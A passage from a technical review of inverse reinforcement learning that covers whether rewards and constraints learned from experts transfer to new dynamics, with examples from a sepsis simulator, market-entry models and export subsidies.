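| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Environment design | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling through the list | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| One policy trained to be robust to changes in dynamics | 0.049 | 0.245 |

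On the uniform lists, where active choice used each environment about equally often, using several environments mattered more than choosing among them. On the uneven lists, active choice concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those most similar to the rest. With only one environment, learning a reward did worse than copying the policy, which is consistent with the theory for a single expert.

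The angles between pairs of environments did not predict which kind of list would be more useful. Rewards learned from the uniform lists transferred better, even though the average second principal angle was only 0.03 radians on those lists, compared with 0.57 on the uneven ones. Ten environments can together determine the reward even if no two of them are enough to determine it well.

The largest saving came in a test with 100 mazes of 49 cells, where the agent earned a reward for waiting at any of three goals. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The theorems don't cover the version without a warm-up, which produced the fivefold saving. On the uneven lists, too, regret on the list itself rose steadily with the length of the warm-up. A warm-up of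 one third raised it by about 15%, and cycling throughout roughly tripled it.

The theory doesn't explain these savings either. The bound for actively choosing environments is better than the bound for cycling through them only if there are more environments than independent directions to learn. In both tests the reward had a separate entry for every state-action pair, so there were more directions than environments.

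About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and active choice often selected them. In an open maze with unreachable goals, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. A demonstration can therefore be informative even when the expert cannot complete the task.

Sometimes the observer has to plan all the demonstrations in advance. For this case, Villin and colleagues give a variant that computes the gains as if the reward were zero. It did nearly as well as the adaptive rule on the random environments but worse than cycling in the mazes, where information about the goals was probably more important for choosing well.

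### When the transition laws are estimates

These results count only the expert's demonstrations and assume that the learner can run or simulate each environment. If the learner has to estimate the transition laws from data, it is also uncertain which environments to choose. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank test for identifying a reward from two experts can then give the wrong answer, because tiny estimation errors can change a matrix's rank.

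Errors in the estimated transition laws usually make the rank too high. If two environments have exactly the same shaping terms, their estimated laws will almost always differ slightly, so the pair will wrongly pass the test for identification. For the same reason, two environments that satisfy the condition for exact transfer will almost always seem to violate it.

Rolland and colleagues therefore add a condition for approximate transition matrices. Singular values show how such a condition can work. The stacked matrix M₁₂ always has one singular value of zero because of the constant rewards, so the pair identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the second-smallest singular value is positive. An error in the matrix changes each singular value by at most the error's largest singular value. If the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds the largest possible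 change, the true pair must pass the rank test.

For the two environments whose "stay" and "switch" buttons swap effects, the second-smallest singular value is 0.2. In the example where a reversed reward nearly fits both experts, it is about 0.14β, where β is the expert's small influence over its next state. At β = 0.01, the observer would need on the order of a million transitions from each state-action pair in each environment to be sure that the two environments together pass.

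A margin can prove that the rank is high, so data can establish that two experts identify the reward. Exact transfer of a reward learned from one expert requires the rank to be low, which data cannot establish because the estimates can never rule out a small enough difference between the environments.

Approximate transfer is easier to establish, because the error bound that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give for estimated principal angles limits both overestimates and underestimates. The observer can add this error to the estimated sin θ_max and use the sum as an upper limit in the regret bound for a single expert. With γ = 0.9 and as many states as actions, the sine can be off by up to 9 times the combined error in the two estimated transition laws. Showing that sin θ_max is at most 0.1 therefore requires a combined error of at most 0.011, even if the two estimated laws are identical.

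## Should the reward and the new policy be estimated together?

Sometimes a learner has only records from the two environments and cannot run either one. For example, a hospital might have logs of its own doctors' decisions and logs from a second hospital with different patients. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each record contains a state, an action and the next state, but no reward. An expert chose the actions in the source data, while the actions in the target data may come from any policy. The learner can recover a reward first and then plan with it, or estimate the reward and the new policy together.

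### The two equations

One expert leaves a free number v(s) for every state, so the method needs a normalization. It fixes the average reward in each state under a policy α that the observer picks:

Σₐ α(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

If α always takes one reference action and g is zero, this is the economists' usual normalization. If α takes all actions equally often, it fixes the plain average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how to find the reward that meets such a condition. Let q̄(s) be the average of q(s,a) under α, and set the expert's temperature to 1. First solve

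q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[q̄(s') | s,a]

and then set

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − q̄(s) + g(s)

This is the representation theorem with v = −q̄, so the reward fits the expert. The reward's average under α is q̄(s) − q̄(s) + g(s) = g(s), as required.

The second equation gives the values of a soft-optimal agent in the target, with discount factor γ' and temperature λ':

Q'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ' E'[λ' log Σ_b exp(Q'(s',b)/λ') | s,a]

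Here E' is the expectation under the target law.

### Two estimators with the same limit

A candidate function's residual is the right-hand side of its equation minus the left-hand side. Kang points out that the obvious approach, minimizing the squared residual over the records, is biased when transitions are random, because each record shows only one of the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to next states worth 0 and 10 with equal probability. The correct prediction, 5, has a squared error of 25 on every record, while a function that wrongly values both next states at 5 has no error.

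Hao and colleagues solve a minimax problem instead. They multiply each residual by a weight that depends on the state and action, then average the results over the data. They choose the weights to maximize this average, and the candidate function to minimize it together with a term that favors small values. Because they don't square the residuals, the randomness of individual next states averages out.

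The modular estimator first solves one such problem for q and computes the reward. It then treats that reward as known and solves a second problem for Q'. The coupled estimator puts both penalties into a single problem and adjusts q and Q' together.

With unlimited data the two give the same answer. If a residual were not zero somewhere, a large enough weight there would make the penalty as large as we like, so the minimizing functions must satisfy both equations exactly. Each equation has only one solution, because its right-hand side shrinks the differences between candidates by a factor γ or γ'. (The theory actually relaxes the target equation to an inequality. Adding a constant to the reward so that it is never negative ensures that the smallest solution of the inequality also solves the equation.)

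### How the coupled problem cancels source error

With limited data, the estimate of q is wrong because the estimated source transitions differ from the true ones and because the fitted function may not fully solve even the estimated equation.

The equation q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, shows the difference between stopping a solver early and estimating the equation wrongly. If the solver stops at 9, the right-hand side is 9.1 and the residual is 0.1. Dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, which is the distance from 9 to the solution. But if the coefficient is wrongly estimated from the data as 0.89, the exact solution is about 9.09, and further solving will not reach 10.

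The modular estimator passes both kinds of error on to the target. An error Δ(s,a) in q changes the reward by Δ(s,a) − Δ̄(s), where Δ̄ is again the average under α. This change enters Q' to first order through the target equation, so halving the error in q halves its effect on Q'.

At the solution of the coupled problem, the derivative of the objective with respect to q must be zero. The source weights therefore take values at which a small change in q changes the source and target penalties by equal and opposite amounts. The modular estimator fixes its source weights before the target is introduced, so nothing offsets the change in the target penalty.

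Eliminating q from the coupled system gives the same result more explicitly. Let P_α be the matrix of transitions between state-action pairs in the source when α picks the next action, and let q* be the correct solution. The source residual equals (I − γP_α)(q* − q), so multiplying it by (I − γP_α)^(-1) gives q* − q. The coupled system in effect adds this correction to q before computing the reward, so the reward in the target equation is correct whatever q was. When the transitions are estimated, the corrected q solves the estimated equation. Accordingly, Hao and colleagues show in Theorem 5.2 that coupling removes the first-order effect of the leftover residual but not that of errors in the estimated transitions.

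Coupling has this benefit only when the modular learner solves the estimated source equation inexactly. The equation is linear, and an exact solution leaves no residual for coupling to cancel. The theorem also counts the modular estimator's unfinished source fit as a separate error, but assumes that any error from unfinished optimization in the coupled problem is negligible. Coupling should help most when the state space is too large for an exact solution. Hao and colleagues warn that the coupled estimator may not do better in every finite sample, because it has to solve a larger problem.

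The argument also assumes that the expert's policy is known. When the learner estimates it from demonstrations, errors in log π still affect the target to first order. An appendix derives a further correction that would remove this first-order effect.

### Coverage and error bounds

The guarantees require the target data to cover the states and actions that the target's optimal policy visits, and the source data to cover those that α visits in the source. The coupled bound also requires the source data to cover whatever the target's optimal policy visits. Coverage is measured by a ratio, and the error bound grows with it. If the new agent would spend 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the source records, the ratio is 100. If the expert never visits the pair, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The expert must also take α's actions reasonably often,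 which is a problem if the reference action is "no treatment" and doctors nearly always treat.

In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) weaken this kind of requirement by pooling demonstrations from many agents with different rewards. They assume that every agent's choice probabilities combine the same few patterns in different proportions. An agent then need not visit every state as long as enough others do.

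Hao and colleagues' finite-sample theorem considers finite sets of candidate functions that include the correct ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the coupled estimate satisfies

‖Q̂' − Q'‖² ≤ 4M₁ √(2 log(2N₁/δ)/n) + 4M₂ √(2 log(2N₂/δ)/n')

The left side is the squared error averaged over the target data. There are n source and n' target transitions, N₁ and N₂ count combinations of candidate functions, and M₁ and M₂ depend on coverage, the discount factors and the size of the values. The modular bound has the same form with different constants, so the cancellation doesn't improve the rate.

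A second theorem turns value error into regret:

regret ≤ B √(kκ) / ((1 − γ') λ' √p_min) × ‖Q̂' − Q'‖

Here B bounds the values, k is the number of actions, κ is the coverage ratio for the target data, and p_min is the smallest probability that the optimal target policy gives any action. Together, the theorems give a regret bound that shrinks with the inverse fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as many records from both environments. The constant can also be very large at low temperatures. If two actions differ in value by 1 and λ' = 0.05, the worse one has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which makes 1/√p_min about 22,000.

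### The sepsis simulator

The experiment uses Michael Oberst and David Sontag's simulator of sepsis treatment, reduced to 128 patient states. At each of 20 steps, a doctor decides whether to give each of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors, so there are eight possible actions. The target keeps the same possible transitions but changes their probabilities slightly, by 0.015 on average in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states). The discount factor rises from 0.95 to 0.975.

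The target data contain 25,000 episodes, and the source data contain between 2,500 and 12,500. The normalization fixes the reward for giving no treatment. The table shows results for source data of 2,500 episodes, averaged over ten datasets with ten training runs each.

| Target temperature | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled | Squared error in state values, modular | Squared error in state values, coupled |
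|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

Coupling reduced the error in state values by about 90% but regret by only 1% to 4%, and the two methods chose almost the same treatments. Adding the same error to the value of every action in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so a method's predictions of patient outcomes can be far off while its treatment choices are nearly right. Coupling is therefore much more useful here for predicting values than for choosing treatments. Its advantage shrank as the source dataset grew but persisted when the average change in the dynamics was about six times as large.

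A method could predict target values well and still recover the reward poorly. One variant started from the modular solution and then corrected it jointly. It predicted target values about as well as the coupled method, but its squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the coupled method and 5.6 for the modular one. Each action's recovered reward is relative to no treatment, so an error in q for no treatment affects the reward of every other action in that state.

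The experiment trained all three methods by gradient steps. There were only 1,024 state-action pairs, so the source equation could have been solved directly wherever the data covered it. Without a comparison to that direct solution, we can't tell how much of the improvement a better modular solver would have matched.

### Regret against which reward?

All the regret figures above, in the theorems and the experiment, use the normalized reward as the standard. If the true reward doesn't satisfy the normalization, the estimator converges to the best policy for a different reward.

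The difference between the two rewards has a simple form. Suppose the true reward's average under α is g(s) + e(s), so that e measures how far the normalization is from the truth. The normalized reward is then the true reward plus the source shaping term c(s) − γ E[c(s')], where

c(s) = −(expected discounted sum of e when an agent follows α in the source, starting from s)

Averaging the shaping term under α confirms this. The sum from s is e(s) plus γ times the sum from the next state, so the shaping term averages to −e(s), which brings the reward's average back to g(s). If e is the same in every state, c is constant and the target policy does not change. Otherwise, the error generally changes the target policy unless the source and target have the same shaping subspace.

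We return to the two-button environment, with a true reward of 1 in state 1, γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1. Suppose the observer has unlimited data and considers two targets. Each button has the other's effect one time in ten in the first target, and always in the second.

| Normalization | Regret under the normalized reward, either target | True regret, slightly unreliable buttons | True regret, swapped buttons |
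|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both buttons is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over both buttons is 0 in both states | 0 | 0.034 | 3.8 |
| "Stay" has reward 0 in both states | 0 | 1.85 | 12.4 |

Setting both averages to zero gives log π plus a constant, so the agent keeps copying the expert. Setting "stay" to zero is worse. An agent that always presses "stay" in state 1 remains there, so the missing reward of 1 per step adds up to 10. After the swap, the agent gets stuck in state 0, as in the earlier example of this normalization. Its value there is almost zero, while an agent with the true reward would have a value of 12.4 (6.4 from rewards and 6.0 from the entropy bonus).

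The source data can't show that a normalization is wrong, and neither can the target records, because they contain no rewards or expert decisions. When the normalization leads to the wrong policy, more records only bring the estimate closer to that policy. Estimating the reward and the policy together doesn't help, because the joint and separate estimators converge to the same limit.

The sepsis experiment doesn't test for this error. Its expert optimizes a simulated outcome, which is +1 when a patient is ready for discharge and −1 when at least two vital signs are abnormal. Hao and colleagues also use that outcome to set the reward for no treatment, which a real observer usually wouldn't know. They measure regret under the normalized reward, so the results don't show whether simulated patients did better.

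Related papers are more explicit about the assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the normalization matters for predictions under new dynamics, but not for comparing policies under the source dynamics. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus state that value differences under another transition law generally require additional restrictions on the reward. They recover the true reward only if it satisfies the normalization. Tran and colleagues make this their first assumption, which is especially demanding in their setting because every agent's true reward must have the same average g(s) even though the agents want different things.

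An observer can sometimes replace the assumption with evidence. If separate records show the outcomes of standard care, the average outcome in each state can serve as g(s), with standard care as α. These outcomes must measure what the expert was pursuing. The method measures reward in units of the expert's temperature, so the observer must know that temperature to convert the outcomes to the same units. If the temperature is 2 and the average recorded outcome in a state is 1, then g should be 0.5 there.

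## What can be predicted when the conditions fail?

When exact transfer fails, rewards that fit the expert equally well predict different behavior in the new environment. An observer can still use a normalization to pick one of them and report what it predicts. The alternative, which economists call partial identification, is to keep every reward that fits and compute the range of predictions. That range may be narrow enough to answer a practical question, such as whether a policy will help, even if it doesn't determine the exact behavior.

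### When a normalization reverses the prediction

Some of the clearest evidence against relying on a normalization comes from changing payoffs while holding the dynamics fixed. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a firm that decides each year whether to be in a market. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 a year to operate, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. Researchers can't infer all three amounts from the firm's choices alone, so they usually normalize the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

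If the scrap value is set to zero, the entry cost that fits the data is −0.5, as if someone paid the firm to enter. A subsidy that covers 10% of the entry cost then acts as a tax, because it removes 10% of this imaginary payment. The table shows the effect on a firm that is outside the market when demand is low.

| Model | Chance of entry before the subsidy | Chance of entry with the subsidy | Change in the firm's value |
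|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 73.0% | 80.3% | +5.5 |
| Scrap value set to zero | 73.0% | 72.5% | −0.3 |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 73.0% | 99.8% | +89.8 |

Setting the fixed cost to zero raises the estimated entry cost to 113.5 and the scrap value to 120. This makes the subsidy worth 11.35 instead of 0.9, and the model predicts that the firm will enter and leave repeatedly. If the government instead pays a fixed 0.9 per entry, all three models make the same prediction, because the payment adds a known amount to the payoff.

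The two models of American farmland that disagreed about a fertilizer tax show a similar reversal in real data, again for a change in payoffs. The first model sets the costs of leaving land unplanted to zero and estimates that planting costs $722 an acre on land that grew crops the year before and $2,584 after a year's rest. The second model infers the costs of leaving land unplanted from land prices, and its estimates for planting are $1,229 and $1,119. Only the second model shows a benefit from resting the land, which lets soil nutrients recover and so saves fertilizer.

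The simulated tax raises the cost of replanting by 10% of this benefit. In the first model the benefit is negative, so the tax acts as a subsidy and cropland grows by 32%. In the second, cropland shrinks by 16%. (The printed formula adds the benefit to the payoff from replanting, but the reported signs fit the average costs only if the formula subtracts it.) Both models give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so a lasting 10% rise in crop returns increases cropland by about 5.7%.

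A statistical test rejected the assumption of zero costs. But the second model assumes that a field's sale price equals its value to the owner. Its estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the cost of planting after a year's rest runs from $284 to $4,020.

Changes in transitions can cause the same problem. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) derives what researchers estimate under each normalization. If researchers set the scrap value to zero, the fixed cost they estimate is the true fixed cost plus today's scrap value, minus the discounted scrap value expected next year. That expectation depends on the old transition law, so the estimate is wrong once the law changes.

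Suppose a hotel chain must buy land to enter a town and can resell it at the going price when it leaves. The price is always 100, and the discount factor is 0.95. A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero will infer that the land costs nothing at entry and 5 for each year of operation, since 100 − 95 = 5. This fits the chain's behavior perfectly. Now suppose the price will fall to 80 next year. Using the land for one year then costs 100 − 0.95 × 80 = 24, but the researcher's model still uses 5, so it predicts too much entry.

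Kalouptsidi and colleagues report that predictions also went in the wrong direction when Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulated a change in transitions. In their own simulation, Kalouptsidi and colleagues changed only the transitions of demand, making each of its three levels equally likely every year. Both normalized models correctly predicted that the chance of entry at low demand would rise from 73% to 87%. The predictions were correct because the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value did not depend on demand.

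### Every behavior the data allow

Instead of choosing a normalization, we can describe all the possible behaviors at once. By the representation theorem, every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert has the form λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]. Subtracting the target's own shaping term, v(s) − γ E'[v(s')], doesn't affect behavior in the target. This leaves

λ log π(a|s) + γ (E'[v(s') | s,a] − E[v(s') | s,a])

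The data are consistent with any policy that is soft-optimal for this reward in the target for some function v. The first term of the reward alone would make the agent copy the expert. The second term corrects for actions now leading to different states, but the correction depends on how much the agent values those states, which can't be determined from the data.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the possible choice probabilities form a connected manifold. This is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape, all in one piece. Its dimension is the rank of a matrix that the observer can compute in advance. The theorem also covers changes in payoffs, but if only the transitions change and the reward is unrestricted, the matrix consists of the differences

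A_a − A'_a

stacked for every action a other than the reference action J. If the rank is zero, the manifold is a single point, and this is the condition for exact transfer.

The proof uses the equation b'_a(π') = b_a + (A_a − A'_a) r_J from the econometric form of that condition. As the unknown vector r_J varies, the right-hand side covers a flat region whose dimension is the rank. Each point in the region determines one policy, so the set of policies is a curved copy of that region.

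The shaping subspaces give the same dimension, n − dim(U_P ∩ U_P'), because the stacked differences send a vector to zero exactly when it gives the same shaping term under both laws. The subspaces always share the constants, so the dimension is at most n − 1. With 100 states and 4 actions, a policy has 300 free parameters, but the possible policies form a set of at most 99 dimensions. The data therefore rule out almost all policies even when exact transfer fails.

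### Narrowing the range with mild assumptions

A low dimension doesn't guarantee a precise prediction. In the two-button environment, let d again be the value of state 1 minus the value of state 0, which is 1 under the true reward but which the data leave free. If each button has the other's effect one time in ten, a soft-optimal agent presses the button that usually leads to state 1 with probability

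1/(1 + exp(−0.9 + 0.18d))

in both states. The possible behaviors form a curve, so the observer knows that the two states have the same probability. But that probability could be anything between 0 and 1.

Assumptions about the size or sign of rewards help a lot with prediction. The table lists the possible probabilities of pressing the button that always or usually leads to state 1.

| Assumption about the reward | Slightly unreliable buttons | Swapped buttons |
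|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Every reward in state 1 is at least as large as every reward in state 0 | 0 to 0.69 | 0.49 to 1 |
| No two entries differ by more than 2 | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Both | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.86 |
| True probability | 0.67 | 0.71 |

For both targets, the set of possible behaviors is one-dimensional, so the prediction can vary in only one independent way. When no two entries can differ by more than 2, the range is about nine times as wide after the swap as with slightly unreliable buttons. The width depends on how much the dynamics changed and how large the rewards can be.

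Inequalities like these shorten the curve without changing its dimension, but equalities can reduce the dimension. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that d independent linear equalities leave at most n − d dimensions, and that a reward with only a few unknown parameters leaves at most one dimension per parameter.

The set is also small when the change affects only a few state-action pairs. The 2026 paper shows that if a policy alters the payoffs of only L pairs, the set's dimension is at most L. The same limit holds when the transitions change at only L pairs, because the correction in the formula for the possible behaviors is zero wherever the transition law stays the same.

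Suppose a one-way door in a 100-cell maze jams, so that pushing it leaves the agent where it is. Only one state-action pair has changed, so there is at most one unknown number, which is how much more the agent values the cell beyond the door than the cell in front of it. If the expert often pushed the door, the observer can't tell whether it wanted to get through or just liked pushing.

### Bounds on a single outcome

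Often the observer cares about one number, such as how often a firm will be active. Finding its range takes two optimization problems, one that minimizes the outcome and one that maximizes it. Both search over rewards and target policies together, subject to three requirements:

- The reward fits the expert's behavior in the source.
- The reward satisfies the assumptions.
- The policy is soft-optimal for that reward in the target.

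If the outcome varies continuously with the reward and the policy, its possible values form an interval. The first two requirements are linear under the assumptions considered here, but the third is not, so a solver may stop at a local optimum and return an interval that is too narrow. Starting the search from several points is safer.

The bounds also assume that the observer knows the distribution of the random shocks to the agent's choices. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) relaxes this assumption and finds the smallest and largest predictions as the distribution varies around an assumed one.

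Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate their method with another simulated firm and a subsidy of 20% of the entry cost, which is a change in payoffs. They add three sets of assumptions in turn:

1. The payoff from staying out is zero, variable profits are known, and the entry and fixed costs are not negative.
2. Profits are at least as high when demand is high. The entry cost is at least one period's profit, but no more than the expected profit from staying in the market forever.
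3. The scrap value is the same at both levels of demand.

| Long-run change | True value | Assumption 1 | Assumptions 1–2 | Assumptions 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being active | −0.064 | −0.124 to 0 | −0.124 to −0.034 | −0.124 to −0.042 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.088 | −0.174 to 0 | −0.174 to −0.047 | −0.174 to −0.057 |
| Value of the firm | 0.95 | 0 to 1.82 | 0.45 to 1.82 | 0.64 to 1.82 |

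The subsidy makes the firm active less often, because cheaper re-entry also encourages it to leave. The first assumption allows an entry cost of zero, in which case the subsidy has no effect, so each interval includes zero. The second assumption rules out a zero entry cost and determines the direction of all three effects. It also rules out a scrap value of zero, the usual normalization. The third assumption reduces the set of possible behaviors from two dimensions to one but hardly narrows the intervals, because it removes few of the extreme cases.

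### Which export subsidy works best?

The 2026 paper also applies the method to records of 64 Colombian knitwear producers from 1981 to 1991. In 2007, Das, Roberts and Tybout used a model of these firms to compare three subsidies, all of which change payoffs but not transitions. They ranked the subsidies by the export revenue each generated per peso spent. A subsidy on export revenue came first, one on the fixed costs of exporting second, and one on the cost of starting to export third.

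The original study set scrap values to zero and assumed that entry and fixed costs never vary. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced these assumptions with the three sets used in the simulation. The table shows the estimated revenue per peso.

| Subsidy | Assumption 1 | Assumptions 1–2 | Assumptions 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
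| 25% of entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The first row is a single number because export revenue is known. The first two assumptions are enough to rank the revenue subsidy first. To confirm the rest of the ranking, the researchers also had to assume that scrap values don't vary with exchange rates or market conditions.

Without that assumption, scrap values might be high when export revenue is low. An entry subsidy would then encourage low-revenue firms to enter and leave repeatedly while high-revenue firms stayed, which would raise the average revenue gained per peso. The paper's introduction suggests that an entry subsidy could then outperform both of the others, but in these estimates it could outperform only the fixed-cost subsidy.

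Every reward that fits the data might still give the original ranking, because the highest figure for one subsidy and the lowest for the other may come from different rewards. Computing bounds on the difference between the two subsidies' figures would show whether any of these rewards changes the ranking.

These ranges also leave out sampling error, which is large with so few firms. Under all three assumptions, the 90% confidence intervals are 13.5 to 18.0 for the revenue subsidy, 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy and 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry subsidy. These intervals overlap, so the data support the published ranking only weakly even when scrap values are assumed constant.

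## When do inferred constraints transfer to new dynamics?

An agent's desired behavior is often easier to describe as a task plus a constraint. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. An observer who knows the task can try to infer the constraint from the behavior of an expert who respects it, then impose it on a new agent in a new environment.

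### Constrained decision processes

A constrained decision process has a reward, a cost function c(s,a) and a budget b. The agent maximizes its reward among the policies whose expected discounted cost is at most b. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) calls a constraint hard if the budget is zero, so that the agent may never take an action with a positive cost. If the budget is positive, the constraint is soft, and the agent may take such actions as long as it stays within the budget in expectation. A constraint binds when the agent uses up its budget.

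*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a soft-optimal policy under a constraint is also soft-optimal without the constraint for the reward r − ξc, where c is the cost and ξ is the penalty per unit of cost. This holds as long as some policy keeps the cost strictly below the budget. The penalty ξ is zero if the constraint doesn't bind. Otherwise it depends on how much the agent could gain by exceeding the budget, and therefore on the dynamics.

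In constrained inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the costs and budgets and infers the reward, whereas in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the observer knows the reward and infers the cost. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes one algorithm for inferring the cost. It alternates between finding the best policy under the current estimate of the constraint and finding the cost function on which that policy exceeds the expert by the most. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics among the applications.

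### Known constraints and an unknown reward

Suppose the observer knows the constraints. Applying the representation theorem to r − ξc shows that a reward fits a soft-optimal expert exactly when

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s') | s,a] + ξ₁c₁(s,a) + … + ξₘcₘ(s,a)

Here c₁ to cₘ are the cost functions of the binding constraints, and each multiplier can be any nonnegative number. So when a constraint binds, the rewards that fit the demonstrations can differ by more than potential shaping.

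The 2023 paper gives an example with one state and two actions. The reward for one action is 2 higher than for the other, and λ = 1, so an unconstrained agent would choose the higher-reward action with probability 0.88. A constraint limits this probability to 0.75, so the expert chooses the action with probability 0.75. An observer who ignored the constraint would infer a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1. An observer who knows about the constraint can infer only that the difference is at least log 3, because any larger difference leads to the same behavior.

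Each constraint cuts off part of the polytope of occupancy measures, leaving a flat face, and an expert with a binding constraint is on that face. Shaping terms are perpendicular to the whole polytope, whereas the cost is perpendicular to the face and points outwards, so adding a positive multiple of the cost to the reward does not move the optimum. Each binding constraint thus adds a half-line to the shaping subspace, and several add the cone that their costs span.

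Exact transfer to one target requires every reward of this form to produce the same policy as the true reward under the target's dynamics and budgets. If the reward is unrestricted, this still requires U_P = U_P', because the observer can add or subtract any shaping term but can only add costs. A constraint that binds in the source must generally bind in the target too. In the example, transfer still holds if the limit is tightened from 0.75 to 0.5, because every reward that fits the expert would give a probability above 0.5 without the limit. Transfer fails if the limit rises to 0.8. The true reward then gives a probability of 0.8, but a reward difference of 1.2, which also fits the expert, gives only 0.77.

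Transfer to every law near the source and to every budget is possible only if the observer identifies the reward up to a constant, as was the case without constraints. Proposition 4.14 of the 2023 paper gives a sufficient test for rewards built from known features. The test uses a matrix whose columns are the features, the shaping terms and all the costs. If its rank equals the rank of the feature columns plus the rank of the remaining columns, no nonzero combination of features equals a combination of shaping terms and costs, and one expert is enough to identify the reward exactly. A reward may be identifiable even when the test fails, because the test also includes the costs of constraints that don't bind.

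The paper's experiment used a grid of 36 cells, where the expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two areas. The new agent had the same dynamics without these limits. Features for the 20 boundary cells pass the rank test, and the reward learned with them had practically no regret. The regret was 0.0017 per step with a feature for every cell, a set that fails the test. When the learner ignored the constraints and treated r − ξc as the reward, the regret was 0.29 with the boundary features and 0.59 with a feature for every cell.

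Ignoring a constraint can be dangerous even if the dynamics stay the same. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) shows that in some constrained problems, every reward that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could infer allows an unsafe optimal policy. Suppose an agent without an entropy bonus chooses between actions with rewards 0 and 1, and may take the better one at most 75% of the time. It will take that action exactly 75% of the time. Without the constraint, this mixture is optimal only if the two actions have equal rewards, and then taking the restricted action every time is optimal too.

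### A reward correction or a separate cost

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to represent what the expert avoids when the observer knows the reward but not the constraint. One is a correction Δ(s,a) that makes the expert optimal for r + Δ with no constraint. The other is a separate cost that makes the expert optimal for r among the policies that keep this cost within the budget. The correction is easier to compute because it merges the cost and its Lagrange multiplier into one quantity, and earlier experiments had found that it worked at least as well.

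Their analysis assumes that the expert maximizes reward without regularization. The observer can query any state and action, and each query returns a next state and one of the expert's choices. For n states and k actions, estimating the whole set of fitting corrections to accuracy ε takes, up to logarithms, at most

4γ²R²nk / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

queries, where R is the largest reward. For the set of fitting costs, the number is

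γ²σ²nk / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²), with σ = √3 γC((3 + γ)R/A_min + 1 − γ)

Here C is the largest cost, and A_min is the smallest nonzero size of any action's advantage, which is the extra reward from taking the action once and then following the expert. Inferring costs takes more data because the observer has to identify the actions that would have earned more than the expert's. The constraint must forbid these actions, and they are hard to recognize if they are only slightly better.

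With γ = 0.9, R = C = 1 and A_min = 0.1, the bound for costs is about 93,000 times the bound for corrections. Both are upper bounds, so learning a cost may not take more data. They also cover only estimation error, not the choice among the corrections or costs that fit.

### How new dynamics outweigh a penalty

Yue and colleagues use an example with two paths to a goal to show how a reward correction can be too weak. The path through an unsafe state has a reward of 2, and the safe path has a reward of 1. The expert takes the safe path, so a correction slightly below −1 at the unsafe state, such as −1.1, is enough to explain its behavior. If the reward of the unsafe path rises or that of the safe path falls, the same correction may no longer keep the agent off the unsafe path, whereas a hard constraint would still forbid it.

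They also work through a ten-cell grid with γ = 0.7. A correction of −3 at the unsafe cell makes the detour worth 2.40 and the unsafe move 1.90. In the target, the goal's reward is 20 instead of 10 and some cells have random moves, so the unsafe move is worth 6.80 and the detour 4.05. Doubling the reward alone would have made the unsafe move better, since the detour would be worth only 4.80 without the random moves.

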